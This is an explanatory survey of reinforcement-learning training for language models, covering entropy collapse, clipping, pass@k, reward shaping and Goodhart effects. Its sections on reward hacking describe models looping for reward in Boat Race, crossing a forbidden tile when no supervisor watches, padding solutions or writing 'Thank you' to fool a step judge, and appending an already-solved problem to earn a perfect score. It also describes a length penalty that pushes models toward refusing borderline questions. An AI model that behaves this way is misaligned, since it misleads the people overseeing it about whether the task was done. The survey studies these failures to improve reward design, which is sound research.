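Language models now often learn from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program checks whether each response is correct. Their entropy, averaged over tokens, tends to fall sharply during this training. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 problems. Ordinary GRPO reduced its entropy from 0.37 to 0.12 with one update per batch of rollouts, and to 0.018 with four.

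The change in entropy from one small update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already favours also earn above-average rewards, which is usual for a competent model. Jin and colleagues tested this by separating the updates. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages left an entropy of 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left 0.88.

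Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that accuracy rises as entropy falls along a regular curve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives their fit as

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance and a and b are fitted constants. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the formula predicts a ceiling of R = b − a. On this account, the model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it has none left. The returns are largest early on. If entropy starts at 0.37, the model has made about 72% of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.12, and about 95% by 0.02.

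Jin and colleagues' results show that this ceiling does not hold in general. The untrained model averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests, and GRPO with one update per batch reached 44.1%. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a ceiling of about 54% and predicts an accuracy of about 26% at an entropy of 0.31. But a model that the adaptive bonus held at that entropy reached 45.4%. The curve also predicts 52% for GRPO with four updates per batch at its entropy of 0.018, but that model reached only 45.0%. The formula may still describe runs without entropy control, since Cui and colleagues fitted it to such runs, but training can achieve higher accuracy at a given entropy than it predicts.

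### Clip-higher

PPO and GRPO limit each update by comparing a token's new probability with its old one. In the usual setting, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from a batch once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value. This limit never affects a token at 90%, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. A token at 1% stops at about 1.2%. At that pace, it needs at least 22 batches to climb from 1% to 50%, however large its advantage.

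In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called clip-higher that shortens the climb to 16 batches. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push rare tokens down faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that, in mathematics training, removing the upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower limit reduces it.

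Clip-higher needs no extra computation, and it prevented collapse in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The table compares it with other methods on the five mathematics tests. Clip-Cov, another method from Cui and colleagues, skips the update for a small share of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Reweighting gives tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is too low.

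| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Only zero or positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
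| Only zero or negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The trained models differ in entropy by a factor of 60, but their average accuracies are within 3.4 percentage points of each other. Preserving entropy improved the number of problems solved in 64 attempts more than it improved average accuracy. The benefit to accuracy may take longer to appear. When Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 samples, ordinary GRPO gained only 1.4 points on the MATH-500 test after the first 100,000 samples and ended at 76.6%, while clip-higher ended at 78.8%. On AIME 2025, a harder competition test, GRPO ended at 9.4% and clip-higher at 13.6%.

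### Too much entropy, and the wrong kind

Raising entropy can also stall learning. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with clip-higher, and entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and unstable, while accuracy levelled off. The variety was partly superficial, because the words at uncertain points in the model's reasoning narrowed from a range that included "wait" and "perhaps" early in training to formulaic ones such as "so" and "let" by step 80. Lowering the upper clipping limit from 1.28 to 1.26 improved the AIME 2024 score by only 2.4% in relative terms, and lowering it to 1.20 reduced the score by 18.6%.

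Wu and colleagues traced the rise in entropy mainly to responses with negative advantages. In GRPO, even a few successes on a hard problem give every failure a negative advantage. The team replaced the group's average in the advantage formula with a quantile, which they set to 0.4. Training then reinforces only the successes on problems the model solves at most 60% of the time, and penalises only the failures on easier problems. About 80% of responses had an advantage of zero after this change, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

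Li and colleagues controlled entropy more directly, by discarding responses with positive advantages when entropy was below a target range and responses with negative advantages when it was above. A constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples, because failures had become too rare to push entropy up reliably. Steadily lowering the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 over the run worked best, reaching 79.9% on MATH-500 and 16.2% on AIME 2025. These experiments suggest that a policy benefits from exploring widely early on and less later.

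Still, no entropy level is good in itself. Jin and colleagues found that entropy during training correlated at −0.89 with accuracy on a programming test, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and only 0.09 on MATH-500. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models with rewards decided by a coin flip and found that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell. On harder problems, however, a 7-billion-parameter model made little progress as its entropy fell. Chen and colleagues explain that concentrating probability can reinforce wrong answers when most of the model's answers are wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run that kept its entropy while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was productive.

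Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, offer an explanation. If p is the chance of success, the entropy of complete responses splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(success or failure) + p · H(among successes) + (1 − p) · H(among failures)

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, with four equally common correct strategies and 16 equally common mistakes. Its entropy is 2.77. If training raises the success rate to 90% and keeps all four strategies, entropy falls to 1.85. If training leaves the success rate at 50% but removes three of the four strategies, entropy falls only to 2.08. The policy left with one correct strategy has higher entropy than the one that kept all four, even though it succeeds less often.

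Yu and colleagues used six algorithms to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, to see which uncertainty real training removes. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500, close to ordinary GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. In comparisons of successes and failures on the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models.

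They also grouped correct responses by solution strategy and found that the trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the original variety. Models that kept more strategies generally solved more problems in 64 attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.81 among the six smaller models and 1.00 among five larger ones. This supports measuring the variety of correct solutions rather than total entropy, but the correlations are weak evidence because each algorithm had only one run at each size.

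### Does training add new solutions?

The loss of variety raises the question of whether training on checkable tasks teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They reasoned that a trained model with new abilities should stay ahead of the original model even when both get many attempts.

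Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more once the number of attempts, k, reached tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The choice among six training algorithms made little difference.

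Both results can hold at once. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%, the average success rate rises from 16% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%.

Hundreds of attempts allow for lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the original model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. A lucky guess is also very unlikely in programming, where a solution must pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model could already generate the trained models' reasoning paths. In contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve.

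Cai and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning can go further if it starts near the limit of the model's ability, and their method raised pass@256. But the method relied partly on worked solutions, so the gain could come from imitation, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings, and it doesn't clearly contradict what they found about reinforcement learning. The result shows that reinforcement learning combined with imitation can add solutions, but not whether reinforcement learning can do so alone.

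Jin and colleagues provide stronger counter-evidence from experiments without a teacher. In 17 of their 19 training variants, the model solved more mathematics problems in 64 attempts than before training. The training data covered neither programming nor instruction following, yet 18 of the 19 variants also solved more programming problems, while all 19 solved fewer instruction-following problems. Sixty-four attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up, and some of the gains may come from answering in the correct format. Even so, the narrowing is not universal and depends on the tasks, the algorithm and the number of attempts.

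The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training on checkable tasks mostly makes the solutions a model already had more reliable, and often makes rare ones less likely. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns could help models get beyond their existing solutions. Reinforcement learning in games such as Go has long produced strategies that the starting policy did not have.

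### When the exploit is the local optimum

A policy can also stop exploring because it has found a loophole. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid tasks designed in 2017. In some tasks, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward records what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao converted the grids into text and used prompts that listed the possible moves but did not mention the goal or the rewards.

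The two most relevant tasks are Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden reward always includes a penalty for crossing it, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile.

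Large models behaved this way without any training on the tasks. GPT-5-mini got into a two-tile loop in Boat Race and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4, compared with GPT-5-mini's 12.7. Unclear instructions explain only part of the problem. Telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the Thinking model's 48.4 without that instruction.

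Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The table gives approximate results for the two largest.

| Task and model | Observed before | Hidden before | Observed after | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
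| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

The Absent Supervisor results for the 7B model come from two of three seeds because the third stalled. The 14B runs on these two tasks stopped before they had fully converged. Both rewards started very low and rose, but the observed reward rose further, creating a gap between them that was not present in the untrained models.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to the models' initial competence. A policy that starts with random moves visits much of the grid before it learns anything, whereas a language model can read the grid and go straight to the nearest reward, so it finds the shortcut at once. GRPO reinforces the shortcut because it earns more reward than the other attempts in the group, and the safe route never appears in the rollouts.

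They tried several remedies:

- **Finer credit.** GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, also compares individual actions taken from the same state. It gave the same results, because no rollout contained the safe route for it to credit.
- **Exploration prompts.** Instructions to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move produced more varied behaviour at first. Once the model came across the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, it settled on it as before.
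- **Longer history.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help it to break out of the pattern.
- **Entropy bonuses.** A coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. Random variation in single tokens does not produce sustained commitment to a different route.

All the runs used groups of only four rollouts. A route that each rollout has a 1% chance of taking would appear in about 4% of such groups, so testing larger groups is an obvious next step.

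Finding the safe behaviour might not have been enough, however. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward in Absent Supervisor is about 40, and the 14B model reached roughly that while still using the shortcut. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned from their loop. Even if both behaviours had appeared in the rollouts, training on the observed reward would have favoured the safe one only slightly, if at all, so these cases need a better reward as well as better exploration.

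In a third task, Island Navigation, models got stuck in a local optimum even though leaving it would have earned more reward. The agent loses a point for every step and has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering, so GRPO reinforced it, although reaching the goal would have earned about 45. The 7B model learned the same behaviour. One run of the 14B model escaped and scored near the maximum, but runs with other seeds did not, so restarting with a different seed could help here.

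Prompting a model to explore can get it to abandon an exploit when it can produce an alternative that earns clearly more reward. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for how well the search engine then ranked relevant documents. Copying the original query already scored 0.663 on one dataset, and many sensible rewrites scored worse, so models trained with earlier methods tended to settle on copying. When the prompt allowed the model to leave queries unchanged, it rewrote 51% of them and scored 0.671. When the prompt encouraged alternatives, it rewrote 95% and scored 0.694. Adding a penalty of 0.02 for copying raised the share of rewritten queries to 99.8% but lowered the score to 0.692, probably because some of the original queries were already the best available.

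## Shaping a reward without creating a loophole

A designer can also help the policy find better behaviour by changing the reward. A sparse reward is given only for completing the task, whereas a dense or shaped reward is also given for partial progress. The extra reward lets the optimiser compare attempts before the first success. But the optimiser also maximises this extra reward, which a policy may be able to collect without ever finishing the task.

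### What intermediate rewards buy and what they risk

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, and the arm earned a reward of 1 for each step the bricks were stacked. With that reward alone it learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack. With an extra 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. With a further 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but then stopped improving. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place on the other brick.

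Several earlier versions of the reward failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Irpan, that point was the bottom face, which rises off the table when the brick tips. In another, the arm learned a grip that did not suit stacking. In a third, it held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for holding stopped before the reward for stacking began. The final version gives between 0.25 and 0.5 per step for holding the brick, depending on how close it is to its place, and 1 for stacking it. If the values were similar in the third version, the arm was stuck in a local optimum created by the intermediate reward.

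The classic case of a policy that earns rewards for progress without making progress is an agent that rode a bicycle in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained the agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 m. On a 20 m radius circle, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 40 m closer to a distant goal, and the other half takes it back without a penalty.

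A policy cannot collect a bonus repeatedly if the designer gives it only once per episode. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which behaviour scores best, and that bonuses given at every step can make delaying the end of an episode worthwhile.

Sometimes the designer can avoid intermediate rewards. Popov and colleagues also started attempts at random points along successful solutions, so that the brick was sometimes already in the gripper. With these starts, every run learned the full task within 1 million steps using only the sparse reward. From the ordinary start, training took several times as many steps even with the best shaped reward. The method requires a demonstrator or a trained policy to supply the starting points.

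### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

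Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back usually costs one. The proof adds up the bonuses over an attempt that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The bonus at step t carries the discount γᵗ, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the two ends remain, which gives the identity in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022):

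G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here G is the original return and G′ is the shaped one. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so neither does Φ(s₀). If the potential at the end is zero, shaping changes every policy's average return by the same constant. The ranking of policies by average return therefore stays the same, including which one is best.

Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal and receives +1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and earns another 10, so walking straight there earns 20. Going back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, so an optimiser that works well will learn to do that instead. Replacing the +1 rewards with a potential-based bonus, where Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, removes this loophole. A step from distance 10 to distance 9 earns −9 − (−10) = 1, and the step back earns −10 − (−9) =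 −1. The 100 steps now earn 0, while walking to the goal still earns 20, half of it from the bonuses. In this example, potential-based shaping penalises the agent for moving away from the goal, which the bicycle's first reward did not do.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential does not have to be accurate, because even a wrong one preserves the order of policies. The form of the bonus matters more. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential-based bonus is the only kind certain to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing about a task's rewards and dynamics.

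### Conditions on the potential

The bonus has to use the same discount factor as the return, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states for its own step rewards. If γ is 0.9 but the designer leaves it out of the bonus, a step forward adds 1 and the step back, which comes later, subtracts only 0.9. The agent then gains 0.1 from each round trip, so it can again collect reward by moving back and forth.

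The potential also has to be zero wherever an attempt ends. Suppose a building has a correct exit worth 1 and a wrong exit worth 0, and the designer mistakenly gives the wrong exit a potential of 5. If γ = 1 and the potential is 0 at the start and at the correct exit, leaving by the wrong exit earns 5 in total, while leaving by the correct one earns 1. Setting the wrong exit's potential to zero brings its total back to 0. Müller and Kudenko stress that the same rule applies when a time limit cuts an attempt short. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a potential that a network learns will not necessarily be zero at the end, so the designer has to impose the condition explicitly.

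Under this rule, if a task gives a reward only at the goal, every attempt that misses it gets the same total, whether it ended one step away or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore suggests that a designer might give up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

A potential may change during training, provided that the bonus for leaving a state subtracts the same amount that the bonus for entering it added.

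### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward is still the best after shaping, even if that reward is flawed. In CoastRunners, a potential based on the distance to the nearest target would have left circling in the lagoon optimal and probably helped the boat find the lagoon sooner.

The guarantee also covers suboptimal policies, whose order and gaps in value stay the same. Klassen notes that a near-optimal policy under the shaped reward is therefore near-optimal under the original one. But the guarantee does not cover which policy a limited training run will reach, or how soon.

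Shaping changes every policy's average return by the same constant, so it leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged, along with the plateaus and local optima of the average return. Any gain in speed must come from how an algorithm estimates the value of individual actions. Many algorithms keep such an estimate, the Q-value, for each action in each state and update it after every step. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these learners make the same updates whether they receive the shaping bonus or start with the potential added to their Q-values, so shaping influences which actions they try first.

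Even an ideal potential can fail to help if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential, the best achievable return from each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, every optimal action earns 0 and every other action earns less. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 lowers its estimate of each action after trying it, so it has to try them all. An agent that starts at −1 rates a poor action it has tried above untried ones, so it keeps repeating that action.

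Discounting can also make the shaping reward misleading at first. With γ = 0.9 and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, an agent standing still ten steps from the goal earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. Over an endless attempt, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, the same as the shaping total for reaching the goal, so the theorem holds. Early in training, however, the agent may learn only that standing still earns a reward.

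*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which makes them easier to tune.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Language-model training can use a sparse outcome reward, which checks only the final answer, or a dense reward from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. *SHAPE* (2026) describes process reward models as expensive to train and vulnerable to reward hacking, and instead estimates a potential for each stage of a solution.

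Here, a potential that meets the conditions can affect training only if the algorithm gives separate credit to individual steps. Standard GRPO instead gives each response one advantage, calculated from its total reward. All responses to a prompt have the same starting state, so the potential adds the same constant to every total, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Most step rewards are not potential-based, and how they are combined matters a lot. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The usual method adds up the scores of all the steps. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 totals 1.0. Adding a harmless step worth 0.9 raises the total to 1.9, although the error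 is still there.

The model learned to score well by writing general thoughts about a problem without solving it. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

Cheng and colleagues then made the value of a response depend on its lowest step score, so that adding harmless steps did not increase it. The model reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps it needed with the outcome reward. Hacking still occurred, but later. At step 270 the rate of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores rose. The model had begun to write "Thank you" or nothing at all. The judge reads from left to right, so it could not detect that no solution would follow and gave these openings high scores.

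Adding an outcome reward for a random tenth of the problems kept training stable. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests at each run's best point, so it leaves out the damage from reward hacking late in training.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Step scores | Step scores and 10% outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
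| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best on all three models, but almost all of the lead behind its 53.3% score comes from one competition test, AMC23. Without that test, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. The evidence that the combination makes training faster and more stable is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final model.

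The outcome reward also failed to prevent some failures. In a run with doubled step rewards, the answer checker marked some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared.

A judge can also assess each step and then give a single verdict on the whole solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 14 billion parameters to explain whether each step was right before giving its verdict. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using only the final verdict as the reward. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for an outcome reward based on the known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that the judge can reject a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning.

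When they paid for the steps directly, the model changed how it divided up its solutions:

- **More steps.** One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30 from this part. Splitting each correct step into four raises that to 0.37. The model split simple operations into ever smaller pieces, and this reward performed worst of those tested.
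- **Fewer steps.** Another reward divided the payment for each step by the number of steps. The model put its entire solution into one step and collected the full amount at once.

Even the single verdict had a loophole. Without a check on the response's format, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated that problem instead and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

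Results elsewhere are mixed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried step rewards based on language-model judges, fixed rules and entropy, on three model sizes and two datasets, and found none effective. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested a stricter design, which rewards a correct answer only if every reasoning step passes a check. Steps receive no separate reward, so splitting or merging them gains nothing if the checker is reliable. Success also becomes rarer, so the starting policy has to produce fully valid solutions at least occasionally.

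### Format rewards and length penalties

A format reward rewards the model for putting its response in the required form, for instance with the answer inside a marked field. Models can learn the form quickly because it is much easier to change than accuracy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Accuracy improved by 0.172 for each unit of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also depended on the answer.

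A designer can make the right format a condition for any reward instead of rewarding it separately. If a correct answer scores 1 and the right format adds 0.2, a model that cannot solve the problem can still raise its score from 0 to 0.2. If the designer instead multiplies the answer's score by 1 for the right format and 0 for the wrong one, the format alone scores nothing. Rahman and colleagues used this second design. It gives no signal to a model that has not learned the format, so they first trained the model to imitate 113,000 correctly formatted solutions.

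Adding more checks to a reward helps only if the checks are reliable. Yao and colleagues also trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, and had a much larger model judge how often the responses showed reward hacking. When they added a bonus for mentioning objects in the image, which a program checked by matching keywords, the hacking rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at all four model sizes. On the chart questions, adding an evidence check, in which a large model judged whether the response reflected the image, lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two results come from different tasks, so the quality of the check may not explain the whole difference.

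Length penalties are meant to stop models from padding their responses, but they can also strengthen an existing incentive to refuse. One of Yao and colleagues' rewards gave 2.0 for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it. It also deducted 0.01 per word and added 0.1 to any response longer than five words. A six-word refusal therefore earned 2.04 and a 100-word answer earned −0.40, so the length penalty widened the gap from 1.5 to 2.44.

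Because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, even a tiny penalty per word strongly favours the shorter of two wrong responses. On problems that the model cannot yet solve, it learns to write shorter wrong responses, which may cut out the reasoning it needs to reach its first correct one. Applying the penalty only to correct responses avoids this, as long as a long correct response still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

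*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a prediction of the remaining length as a potential. This gives the model feedback on each token without changing the task's objective. Because the objective stays the same, the potential cannot replace a length penalty when the designer prefers shorter answers. The predictor also depends on the current policy, so when both are updated together, the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the objective unchanged no longer applies directly.

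### Bounded and centred scores

A reward model's raw scores have no natural upper limit, so a response that exploits an error may score far above any honest one. *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* describes a method, Preference-as-Reward, that converts the raw score r into a value between 0 and 1:

R = σ((r − μ)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is a reference score for the same prompt, such as the average, and τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, raw scores of 0, 3 and 10 become 0.50, 0.95 and 0.99995. Raising the raw score from 3 to 10 now adds less than 0.05 to the reward instead of 7, so training pushes the policy only weakly towards extreme scores. The post reports that this stabilises training and delays reward hacking, but gives no figures.

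The conversion still changes what the model learns under GRPO, although the post also considers the method largely redundant there because GRPO already centres and rescales the scores. GRPO does limit how far one response can stand out, since no advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16. But in a group with raw scores of 0, 3 and 10, GRPO alone gives advantages of −1.03, −0.32 and 1.35, so it discourages the middle response. After the conversion, the advantages are −1.41, 0.60 and 0.81, and the middle response gets almost as much encouragement as the top one. This is an improvement if the score of 10 comes from an exploit.

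However, the conversion never changes the order of the responses, so best-of-n still selects an exploit if it has the highest raw score. Flattening the scores can also slow learning. If the reference score stays fixed while the policy improves, most responses end up on the flat part of the curve, where raw scores of 5 and 6 differ by only 0.004 after conversion. The reward variance is then very low, and training can stall even if the higher score reflects a better response.

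## Why stronger optimisation exploits errors in a reward

A response can earn a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The optimiser uses only the score, so it reinforces both. Similarly, the highest bid in an auction tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-n. The more responses the method draws, the more likely it is that the proxy badly overrates the top-scoring one. How much harm this does depends mainly on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

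### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X that has nothing to do with V:

U = V + X

Suppose also that V and X both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The average true value of responses with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · Cov(V, U) / Var(U)

Because X is independent of V, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V), and Var(U) equals Var(V) + Var(X). The share of any gain in score that is real is therefore

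Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true value and the error have equal variances, half of the gain in score is a gain in true value. With both variances at 1, the highest-scoring of 10 responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 averages 4.58 and 2.29. If the error has a variance of 9 instead, only a tenth of the gain in score is a gain in true value, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 10.25 but an average true value of 1.03.

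The score overstates the improvement in each case, but the true reward still rises with n, so stronger optimisation is still worthwhile. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and its large values become rare fast enough, selecting for ever higher scores raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

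### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values of such an error are uncommon but not negligible, and a very high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from a good response with a moderate error.

For example, suppose half of all responses are good and worth 1, half are worth 0, and we keep only the responses whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as raising n in best-of-n. The table compares two kinds of error, one normal with variance 1 and the other heavy-tailed, exceeding any x above 1 with probability 1/x².

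| Threshold | Good responses among those kept, normal error | Good responses among those kept, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

To pass a threshold of 5, a good response needs an error above 4 and a bad one needs an error above 5. Under the normal distribution, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.6 times as likely, so a high score is only weak evidence of quality.

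Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart and show that limiting KL divergence does not rule it out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result for power-law errors, with a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores. Still, an independent error cannot push the average below its starting level under this kind of selection, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold.

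Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's responses, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found a maximum of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the test measured whole scores rather than errors, and samples of this size can miss very rare extremes.

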